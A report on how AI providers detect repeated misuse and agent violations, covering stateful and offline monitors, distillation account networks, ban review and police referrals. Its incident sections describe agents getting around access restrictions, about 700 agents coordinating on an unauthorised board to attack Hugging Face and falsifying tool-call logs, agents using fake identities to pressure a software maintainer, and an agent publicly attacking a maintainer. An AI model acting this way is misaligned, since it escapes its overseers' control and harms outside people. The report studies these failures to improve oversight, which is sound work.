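Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks in ordinary traffic, which came mostly from coding and web-browsing agents. In each attack, an AI agent divided a hacking exercise among separate accounts. They ran the test five times with different samples of the ordinary traffic. The standard and stateful monitors both used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The table shows the share of attacks in which each monitor refused at least one harmful request, and the share of benign conversations in which it refused something by mistake.

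| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the same false positive rate of 1.47%, the stateful monitor caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100. The test included only 50 attack campaigns, so the difference is five or six, and repeating the test with new benign traffic doesn't add more campaigns. The result in the last two rows is more impressive, because the stateful monitor reached the same recall with less than half as many wrongful refusals.

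It also tended to refuse earlier. Brown and colleagues counted the harmful steps an attacker completed before the first refusal, using the full length of the attack if the monitor missed it. One summary of these counts fell from 37.2 steps to 25.4. But a refusal after 25 steps may come too late, and a campaign counts as caught even if the attacker continues from another account.

Percentages make the wrongful refusals easy to underestimate. In Brown and colleagues' example, 272 harmful conversations are mixed in with 27,200 benign ones. At a wrongful refusal rate of 1.47%, the monitor refuses something in about 400 of the benign conversations. Even if it also refused something in every harmful conversation, only about 40% of the affected conversations would be harmful. At the setting that catches 85% of campaigns, about 1,170 benign conversations are affected, so at most 19% of the affected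 conversations would be harmful.

A refused request does much less harm than a ban, so a provider might accept this for hacking. The provider should not count the refusals as strikes against the accounts, because some of the evidence behind each refusal came from other people.

The test's rules also differ from what most providers would want. They prohibited hacking exercises that students and professionals solve legitimately, so that the monitor would have realistic attacks to detect. The false positive rate therefore measures how often the monitor flags ordinary coding and browsing, and it may be much higher for people who work in security.

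Only about 1% of requests went to the judge, so response times for the other 99% stayed close to those of the standard monitor. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would still delay about 100,000 of them.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities, and their findings led to changes in the final design. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same jailbreak in new sessions and accounts. But Brown and colleagues say that it does not solve distributed misuse, and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

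### When benign traffic grows

Brown and colleagues say that their monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows, but the published figures don't show this clearly. The gap in recall is 6 to 12 points with 10 benign conversations per harmful one, and about 11 points with 100. The false positive rates also differ between the two tests, so the gaps aren't directly comparable.

The advantage will probably shrink as clusters receive more benign requests, because more of those requests will look mildly suspicious by chance. Suppose that 1% of benign requests on a topic score above the minimum, and that three such requests are enough to send a cluster to the judge. A cluster with 30 benign requests has a 0.3% chance of reaching three, but one with 300 has a 58% chance. Popular topics would therefore go to the judge often, just as heavy users eventually reach any fixed number of strikes.

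Raising the threshold would fix that but would also make small campaigns harder to detect. A larger background can also keep the attacker's requests from reaching the judge, which reads only a fixed number of the cluster's highest-scoring entries, because some benign requests may score higher than his.

A real service may have far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. If one conversation in 10,000 belongs to a campaign, a provider with 10 million conversations a day has 1,000 harmful ones to find. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, it would also wrongly refuse something in about 147,000 benign conversations. The provider could reduce this number by running the monitor only on traffic that a first check, one that takes little compute, considers relevant, such as requests about computer security. It could also adjust each cluster's threshold to account for how many requests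 the cluster has received.

### Searching the log afterwards

A provider that doesn't need an immediate answer can search more thoroughly. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, present Meerkat, a system that examines a stored set of transcripts. The user describes the prohibited behaviour in plain language. Meerkat then works as follows:

1. It turns the transcripts into embeddings and sorts them into clusters, which it arranges in a hierarchy from broad topics to narrow ones.
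2. An AI agent looks over the clusters, along with any scores from a standard monitor, and chooses the most promising groups.
3. The agent reads transcripts from those groups, compares them with ordinary ones and follows up anything suspicious elsewhere in the set.
4. It gives a verdict on the whole set, names the transcripts that together show a violation, and scores how likely each transcript is to be part of one.

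The agent can reconsider a group it had dismissed. A monitor that must answer within seconds can hardly do this. But an offline search can only find an attack after the requests have gone through.

The researchers used eight collections of transcripts, five of which had correct labels. Of those five, two contained divided attacks, one in computer security and one in biology. Two others covered agents that cheat at tasks, and the fifth covered agents that secretly pursue a harmful side task. The remaining three collections were public records of agents taking coding and security tests, which the researchers checked by hand. They found, for example, that agents had cheated in 16 of 464 successful runs on CyBench, a security test.

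For the divided attacks, each set had about 120 or 600 transcripts, six of which belonged to the attack. The table gives each method's average precision, which is higher when the method ranks those six above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.05 in the smaller sets and 0.01 in the larger ones.

| Attack and set size | Model | Meerkat | Agent without clusters | Bayesian monitor | One transcript at a time |
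|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.243 | 0.125 |
| Cyber, 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.445 | 0.842 | 0.332 | 0.199 |
| Cyber, 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.098 | 0.456 | 0.081 | 0.011 |
| Cyber, 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.297 | 0.136 | 0.053 | Not reported |
| Biology, 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.593 | 0.572 | 0.176 | 0.054 |
| Biology, 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.246 | Not reported |
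| Biology, 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Biology, 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.020 | Not reported |

The Bayesian monitor combines scores for individual transcripts with features of their clusters, such as how similar the members are. Stein and colleagues also tested the buffer of suspicious requests described in the last section, which did worse than the Bayesian monitor in every row of the table.

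Another method did better than Meerkat in four of the eight rows, twice by a wide margin, so these results don't support Stein and colleagues' claim that Meerkat outperforms the simpler approaches in all settings. In two of the other four rows, Meerkat's lead is too small to mean much. Reading across transcripts clearly works better than judging them one at a time. It is much less clear that sorting them into clusters first helps the agent, since the agent without clusters did far better in two of the rows.

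Every set in this test contained an attack. The results therefore show how well Meerkat finds the transcripts involved once a provider knows there was an attack, but not how often it would flag innocent users in a log without one.

More computing power helps. On one difficult case with 600 transcripts, Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat with GPT-5.4 ten times at each of four levels of effort. As effort increased, the share of runs that ranked the transcripts better than chance rose from 10% to 50%, but the model used 13 times as many tokens. A provider could use the same number of tokens for 13 low-effort runs, which would have a 75% chance of at least one success if they were independent, but it would need a way to tell successful runs from failures. The researchers report token use but not the cost in money.

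Scale is a bigger obstacle. A provider with 10 million sessions a day would need almost 17,000 sets of 600. If it divided the sessions at random, the chance that at least two of an attack's six transcripts landed in the same set would be about one in 1,100. The provider therefore has to group related sessions first, perhaps with the online monitor or account links, and then run Meerkat on those groups.

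Stein and colleagues also warn that linking requests from the same person can reveal who that person is. They assume that a provider would strictly limit who can see the logs and remove names from them. To ban someone, a provider must eventually reconnect the evidence to an account, but it should do that only after a reviewer has confirmed the violation.

### Distillation networks

The largest published cases of linked accounts involve distillation, training one AI model on another's answers. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic prohibits others from covertly distilling Claude. It also doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account.

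Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described larger campaigns and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. The table gives three cases in which Anthropic published both the number of accounts and the number of exchanges or requests.

| Company accused | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Period | Average per account per day |
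|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 850 |
| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

A limit on requests per account might catch Alibaba's accounts, but six or 13 requests a day is ordinary use. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage, describes two warning signs of such an operation: an account that sends thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and a large number of new accounts appearing at once. Given these averages, only the second sign would probably expose a network like Moonshot's.

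The content of a single request often doesn't show that it is part of a coordinated effort. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which anyone might send. The prompt became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Using HyperLogLog to estimate how many separate accounts use each prompt template would help detect this pattern.

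Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence to link the accounts. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, had identical traffic patterns and were active at coordinated times. For all three companies accused in February, Anthropic also compared internet addresses and request metadata, the technical details sent with each request. The metadata for Moonshot matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Other companies in the industry sometimes confirmed that they had seen the same actors.

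Chinese companies often reach Claude through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of fraudulent accounts. A shared card or address may therefore show only that two accounts belong to the same reseller. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who attributed all of a pool's traffic to one company would blame it for what others did.

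A single account can also mix the activity of unrelated people. Anthropic investigated an account used to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay that had served more than a dozen unrelated customers within days, and only one of them had asked for the application.

Some of the people in these logs did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Proxy services also use stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software call the model. The right response to a stolen key is to cancel it and tell the owner, because banning the owner would punish the victim.

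Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one by one. This approach also has limits, since Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned its first pool of nearly 5,000.

When the link between accounts is less certain, Anthropic can require an account holder to verify their identity and ban the account if they fail. This is a sensible response to a weak link because an innocent person can usually pass the check and keep the account. It works less well for people who lack suitable documents or have no good reason to trust the company with them.

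All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents them as allegations, and Adevărul reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but it gives no false positive rate for its links and doesn't say how many innocent customers lost their accounts.

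## Repeated prohibited actions by AI agents

Sometimes the AI agent itself breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was supposed to post its test results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The test's public instructions for participants were to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. The account holder in a case like this may be the victim, so strikes and bans would often punish the wrong party.

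### A run, a set-up or a model version

The right response to an agent's repeated violations depends on whether they are specific to one run, to one customer's set-up (the instructions, tools and tasks the customer gives its agents) or to a model version.

| Where violations repeat | Likely cause | Response | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one run | The agent keeps trying after something blocks it | Stop the run and repair any damage | Run the same task again several times |
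| Across one customer's runs | Bad instructions, an impossible task or hostile text that the agent reads | Contact the customer and pause the set-up | Run the same set-up with another model |
| Across many customers' runs of one model version | A disposition that all copies share | Limit the model's tools or withdraw it | Run the same tasks with an earlier version |

Counting violations by account can miss a fault in a model version. Suppose a version takes a prohibited action in one run in 10,000, whoever uses it. A customer with 300 runs a month would have a violation about once every three years, so hardly any account would stand out. But if the version does 10 million runs a day, the provider would log about 1,000 violations a day. The provider needs to count by model version as well as by account.

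The opposite mistake is to blame the model for violations caused by a bad set-up. Withdrawing a model affects every customer, so the provider should first change one thing at a time and see whether the violations stop. This is slow for rare behaviour, since ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. Replaying a transcript from just before the violation is quicker. After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, Anthropic altered the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then tested how the model behaved.

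If the model is at fault, the next step is to find out why. According to The Decoder, the research organisation METR wants investigators to ask whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

### Monitoring sequences of actions

Many safety controls check one action at a time. Posting to GitHub is ordinary for a coding agent, but in OpenAI's test it was a violation because the model had been told to post only to Slack, and because it got around restrictions on outside access to make the post. A monitor that reads the trajectory (the whole sequence of actions so far) can compare the post with the instruction.

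Monitoring can also detect persistence. OpenAI reports that earlier models gave up on the GitHub step, while the new model spent an hour finding a way to complete it. Twenty variations on a blocked action suggest that the agent is working against the restriction, though a single attempt may be an accident.

A monitor that judges every action separately is also more likely to raise a false alarm as a run gets longer. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, a harmless run of 2,000 actions has an 86% chance of at least one flag. A monitor that reviews the whole run so far every 50 actions makes only 40 decisions, which at the same error rate gives a 4% chance. However, a violation may continue for almost 50 actions before the next review. The monitor also has to read 41,000 actions in total, about 20 times as many as the run contains. It could read summaries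 of the earlier actions instead, but a summary might leave out a relevant instruction.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a trajectory monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This suits cases where an agent has strayed from its user's wishes, but it doesn't stop a user who wanted the violation.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no recall or false positive rate. The model didn't always misbehave in the same way on replay. OpenAI also already knew about these situations, so the result may overstate how well the safeguards would handle new ones. The "low severity" label is debatable too, because in one of the missed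 cases the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' computing resources without a good reason.

### Reviewing internal agents afterwards

AI companies use agents for their own safety research and model training, where a misbehaving agent could do unusual damage. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how companies review these agents' work. Monitors read the agents' transcripts and flag suspicious activity, then people judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. This review is "offline", meaning it happens after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the first violation but may prevent later ones.

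GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about their offline monitoring. Both test it with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts staff construct to include the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts. But later filters can discard a flag before anyone sees it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks reach a human reviewer.

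The difference can be large, because the losses multiply:

share of attacks escalated = share of activity monitored × share flagged × share that survives the filters × share that reviewers escalate

If these shares were 90%, 95%, 70% and 90%, reviewers would escalate only 54% of attacks, although the company could truthfully say that its monitors flag 95%.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. Suppose there are 100 violations and employees notice only the ten most blatant. A monitor that flags those ten and misses the other 90 would score 100% on OpenAI's measure, but its true recall would be 10%.

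GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also recommends that they make the synthetic attacks realistic and report how long detection takes. Detection time matters most for repeated violations. If an agent breaks a rule once an hour and review takes two days, the agent will break the rule about 48 times before anyone responds.

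### When most of the agents take part

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the logs. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

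OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | The first message appears. Within a few hours, over 50 agents have sent more than 1,000 messages. |
| 10 July | Agents begin to request access to private datasets on Hugging Face. |
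| 11 July | Hundreds of agents turn to the attack. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concern it. |
| 12 July | Many runs end, for reasons the investigators could not determine. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the contents of the board for investigation. |

The logs therefore contained a clear warning more than two days before the attack. Agents that are meant to be isolated should exchange no messages, so a monitor could have raised an alert at the first one. But the monitor would have had to cover the system that contained the messages, which existed for another purpose.

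Of the agents on the board, 58% joined the attack, so comparing agents with their peers would not have singled out the offenders. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. Anomaly detection within that group would have ranked the few that did not join as the most unusual.

A wider comparison would have worked better. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them took part. Comparing the agents with those of the previous month might not have helped, because OpenAI says its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May.

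OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion and gave the investigators about 285 transcripts. A later search for the location of the board found 1,196. To check for missed transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. This check is a good way to estimate recall because it compares two separate records, but it misses agents that only read the board or communicated elsewhere.

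The transcripts were not fully reliable either. At least 96 of about 1,300 contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so the log showed one command while the system ran another. The known falsifications were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. A provider should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records that the agent can't change, such as network logs on a separate system.

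The three investigators could not read all the relevant transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of tokens. They used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

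It is hard to tell whether the model or the test set-up was more to blame. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which suggests a shared disposition. But the report doesn't give the number of agents running on each model in the whole test, so outsiders can't compare how often each model's agents took part. The test also contributed. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into as instructed, and an agent with an impossible task has more reason to cheat.

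The agents also influenced each other by assigning work on the board, so 700 participants are much weaker evidence about the model than 700 separate runs would be. Stopping one run would have left its messages on the board for the others. In such a case, the provider needs to stop the whole group and close the channel.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted simulated hacking exercises. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. AISI has found no resulting harm.

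The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general network monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and stopped the runs within an hour. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand. The most serious case lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026). AISI acknowledges that a monitor watching the runs in real time could have caught it sooner.

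If AISI had instead read a few runs at random, it could easily have missed the problem. The table shows the chances, assuming reviewers recognise every unauthorised action they read.

| Runs read | No affected run seen | Two or more affected runs seen | Most serious run seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 41% | 19% | 8% |
| 20 | 15% | 51% | 16% |
| 30 | 5% | 76% | 25% |

Someone who read 20 of the 122 runs would probably find a violation but would have only an even chance of learning that it had happened in more than one run. They would probably miss the most serious case, in which an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Reading every run is the sensible choice for a set this small.

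The full review also allows a comparison between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to misbehave and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The other five models had about nine runs each, all clean. A model that misbehaves in more than a quarter of its runs could still produce nine clean ones, so these results are weak evidence about any one model.

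However, the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents reused accounts and material it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token exposed by another lab's agent in one of its two actions. Without that agent, GPT-5.6 Sol might have taken only one action.

The set-up was partly responsible too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had no permitted way to finish the task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The results justify AISI's decision to suspend similar tests. They are weaker grounds for withdrawing a model from ordinary customers, because those customers don't get it with its cyber filters switched off.

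### Tracing an agent to its owner

AISI and OpenAI could look up which runs were theirs. The target of an attack usually can't. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack, but the traffic didn't identify OpenAI as the source, and the connection emerged only when the two companies' investigations met. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace an agent to the account that runs it:

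1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places markers in something the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent reads them.
3. It sends the markers and a narrow time window to AI companies.
4. Each company searches the sessions active in that window and lists those that contain at least *m* of the *k* markers, along with their accounts.

The simplest marker is a unique string, such as an invented reference code in a support message. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with such strings when the agent's owner isn't trying to hide. Ordinary processing can still destroy the string, for example if a voice agent mishears it or a browsing agent summarises the page.

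An owner who wants to hide can have software reword everything before it reaches the model. Here the researchers use features of meaning or style that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the topic of a page. Each feature is common in ordinary sessions, so only a combination of them can identify the agent.

The next table gives a calculated example. It assumes that the window contains 10,000 ordinary sessions, that each feature appears in 10% of them, and that the search recognises 90% of the markers in the agent's session. Each appearance and each recognition is assumed to be independent of the others.

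| Markers placed | Matches required | Chance of finding the agent | Innocent sessions listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 92% | about 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 95% | 0.03 |

Using more markers improves both figures and makes evasion harder. If the authority chooses its markers from 30 known features and requires seven matches, an owner would have to remove 24 of the 30 from everything the agent reads to be certain of escaping. The researchers choose features that the agent needs for its task, so removing them makes the agent less effective.

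The number of innocent matches grows with the number of sessions in the window, so a provider with a million sessions would list about three innocent ones even with nine markers. The published test used only 300 unmarked sessions for hacking agents, which is too few to establish the false positive rate in that setting. Even with no false matches among them, the true rate could be as high as 1%, or 100 innocent sessions in 10,000.

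The method can't trace an agent whose language model runs on its owner's computers, and it fails if the provider keeps no searchable text. If the authority can't contact the agent directly, it must also predict where the agent will go next. A match leads only to an account, which may be stolen or belong to a reseller. It also identifies only a single session, so the provider still has to read the account's history to find out whether the violation was repeated.

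### What public posts reveal

People without access to logs can still learn something from what users publish. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts about AI systems that deceived their users or acted against their wishes. The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, and they applied several filters to the results.

| Step | What remained |
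|---|---|
| Search for keywords in posts with an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| A low-cost language model removes posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reads each post and its images, and scores the evidence at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 posts |
| The researchers merge reports of the same incident | 698 incidents |

Some of the 183,420 posts may not be credible reports, because the first model was instructed to keep borderline cases. The second model was instructed to be conservative. A score of 5 means the post shows clear evidence and a mundane explanation is less plausible, though the evidence may be incomplete or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182.

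To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint verdict slightly more closely than they agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to establish a false positive rate when only one post in 200 passes. If the model wrongly passed 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, that would account for about 370 of the 895 posts that passed. Screenshots are also easy to fake, and the researchers could only filter out implausible ones.

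Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the increase in incidents may reflect more misconduct, more use of agents or more attention to well-documented cases. Nobody knows how many agent runs there were, so researchers can't use the posts to separate these explanations. If the number of runs doubled and users became 50% more likely to post about an incident, misconduct per run would have risen only about 1.6-fold.

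Reporting bias also affects which incidents appear. Users are likely to notice a deleted database and post about it, but they cannot report a deception they never detect. The collection is therefore more useful as a source of examples than as a measure of frequency. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent proposed a change to a widely used software library and, when the maintainer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him. The public posts rarely show whether such behaviour repeats across a customer's set-up or a model version, but a provider can check by searching its own log for similar cases.

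## Review, bans and appeals: measuring missed actors and wrongful flags

When a customer rather than the model is responsible for the violations, reviewers read the flagged transcripts, and the provider may then warn the account holder, limit their access, ban them or call the police. Banned users can usually appeal. Mistakes are hard to count because offenders who escape detection have no reason to complain, and innocent people who lose their accounts may move to a competitor instead of appealing.

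### From a flag to a ban

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn, throttle, limit, suspend or ban users when it suspects a violation. It doesn't treat a real-time block as proof of a violation, which is fair, since a block only shows that a monitor flagged a request. People who work in security or the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards, which should prevent some of the false flags their work would otherwise keep triggering.

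For businesses that use the API, warnings depend instead on thresholds of violating behaviour across the customer's entire API account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A customer with 100,000 end users could reach a threshold even if no single user came close to it. Anthropic may also put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, which affects members whose own accounts are in good standing. Those members can request a review when they log in.

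Human review protects innocent people more than any other step, but reviewers have to be extremely accurate. The test in the first section flagged 90 offenders and about 10,000 innocent accounts. A reviewer who recognised 95% of the offenders and wrongly confirmed 1% of the innocent accounts would confirm about 86 offenders and about 100 innocent accounts.

| Review before a ban | Offenders banned | Innocent accounts banned | Share of bans that are wrong |
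|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10,000 | 99% |
| One reviewer | 86 | 100 | 54% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 81 | 1 | 1% |
| Two reviewers, the second repeating half of the first's mistakes | 81 | 50 | 38% |

A reviewer who correctly clears 99% of innocent accounts will still ban more innocent accounts than guilty ones, because so many of the flagged accounts are innocent. A second review almost removes the problem, but only if the second reviewer decides without knowing the first verdict. Reviewers who see "confirmed violation" at the top of a file will probably agree with it too often.

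### When repetition is the offence

Anthropic's list of reasons for banning an account begins with repeated violations of its usage policy. The policy also prohibits a banned person from returning through another account, whether new, old or borrowed. Any use of that account is then a violation, even a request for a recipe. The only evidence of the violation is the link between the two accounts, so a wrong link gets an innocent user flagged as an offender.

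In October 2026, Anthropic announced a rule that makes repetition part of the violation. Since 12 November, its policy has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the rule covers only extreme cases in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research on the model remain allowed.

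A monitor that counted insults would enforce this rule badly. Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* reports on the company Searchable's analysis of more than 8 million messages that American volunteers sent to three chatbots over a year. A third of the users had sent at least one swear word, insult or slur, most often because the chatbot had ignored their instructions or got something wrong. The volunteers may not be typical, but rudeness is too common to be much evidence of cruelty.

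Neither "sustained" nor "needless" has a numerical threshold, and Anthropic has published no comprehensive definition of abuse, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about the same user, and they can't calculate a false positive rate until they agree on what counts as a violation. The main penalty is mild. Claude ends the conversation, but the user can usually start another one immediately.

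### When a provider calls the police

Referral to the police is the step where a mistake can do the most harm. OpenAI told CityNews that it refers an account only if the activity indicates "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026, on a case discussed below). The company said it limits referrals because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

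Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes one referral. In September 2026, a user wrote to Claude, in what she called a diary, that she would attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software escalated the conversation, and a human reviewer found the threat credible and reported it. Deputies detained the woman without incident, and she faces a felony charge.

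At least two other Claude conversations had reached the police since August. One led to an arrest in San Antonio. In the other, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive and said he had bought a rifle, but police did not arrest or charge him. OpenAI reported a ChatGPT user to the FBI over a message about killing his former girlfriend, and he later pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats to kill.

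These cases can't show how often referrals are mistaken. News outlets tend to hear about a referral when it leads to an arrest, and much less often when police find nothing wrong. Anthropic's report on government requests doesn't show this either, because it leaves out referrals that the company makes on its own initiative. A useful report would give the number of referrals, the number that led to a charge, and the number that police closed as harmless.

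### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) reports that the company's abuse monitoring had flagged conversations describing violent scenarios. UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw a sign of real violence and urged managers to warn the authorities, but the managers decided that the account didn't meet the threshold for doing so.

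Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI found the second account only after police had released the shooter's name. The shooter had somehow got past the company's systems for stopping banned users from opening new accounts.

By most of the measures in earlier sections, monitoring worked. The monitor flagged the account, people read it, and OpenAI banned it, so the case would count as a success in a test of recall and as a correct ban in the published figures. The misses came afterwards, when OpenAI decided against a referral and then failed to recognise the same person on another account. A provider that measures only whether it flags offending accounts will not detect either miss.

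The failure to find the second account is the clearer mistake. The referral decision is harder to judge, because everyone now knows the outcome. It depends on how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025, which OpenAI hasn't said. Suppose that 200 accounts a year each have a 10% chance of belonging to someone who will attack, and another 20,000 each have a 0.1% chance. Each group then contains about 20 dangerous people. Referring the first group would send police to nine harmless people for every dangerous one, which many would accept, but referring the second would send them to 999 harmless people for every dangerous one.

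Later reporting has made the case look worse for OpenAI. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relayed a further allegation that the chatbot had given advice on weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. Any such chats after the June ban must have been on an account that OpenAI had not yet banned. If the allegations are true, the monitor may have missed violations on the second account too.

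OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who evade bans, to give priority to the highest-risk offenders and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. British Columbia has since sued the company for not warning the police.

### What the ban figures count

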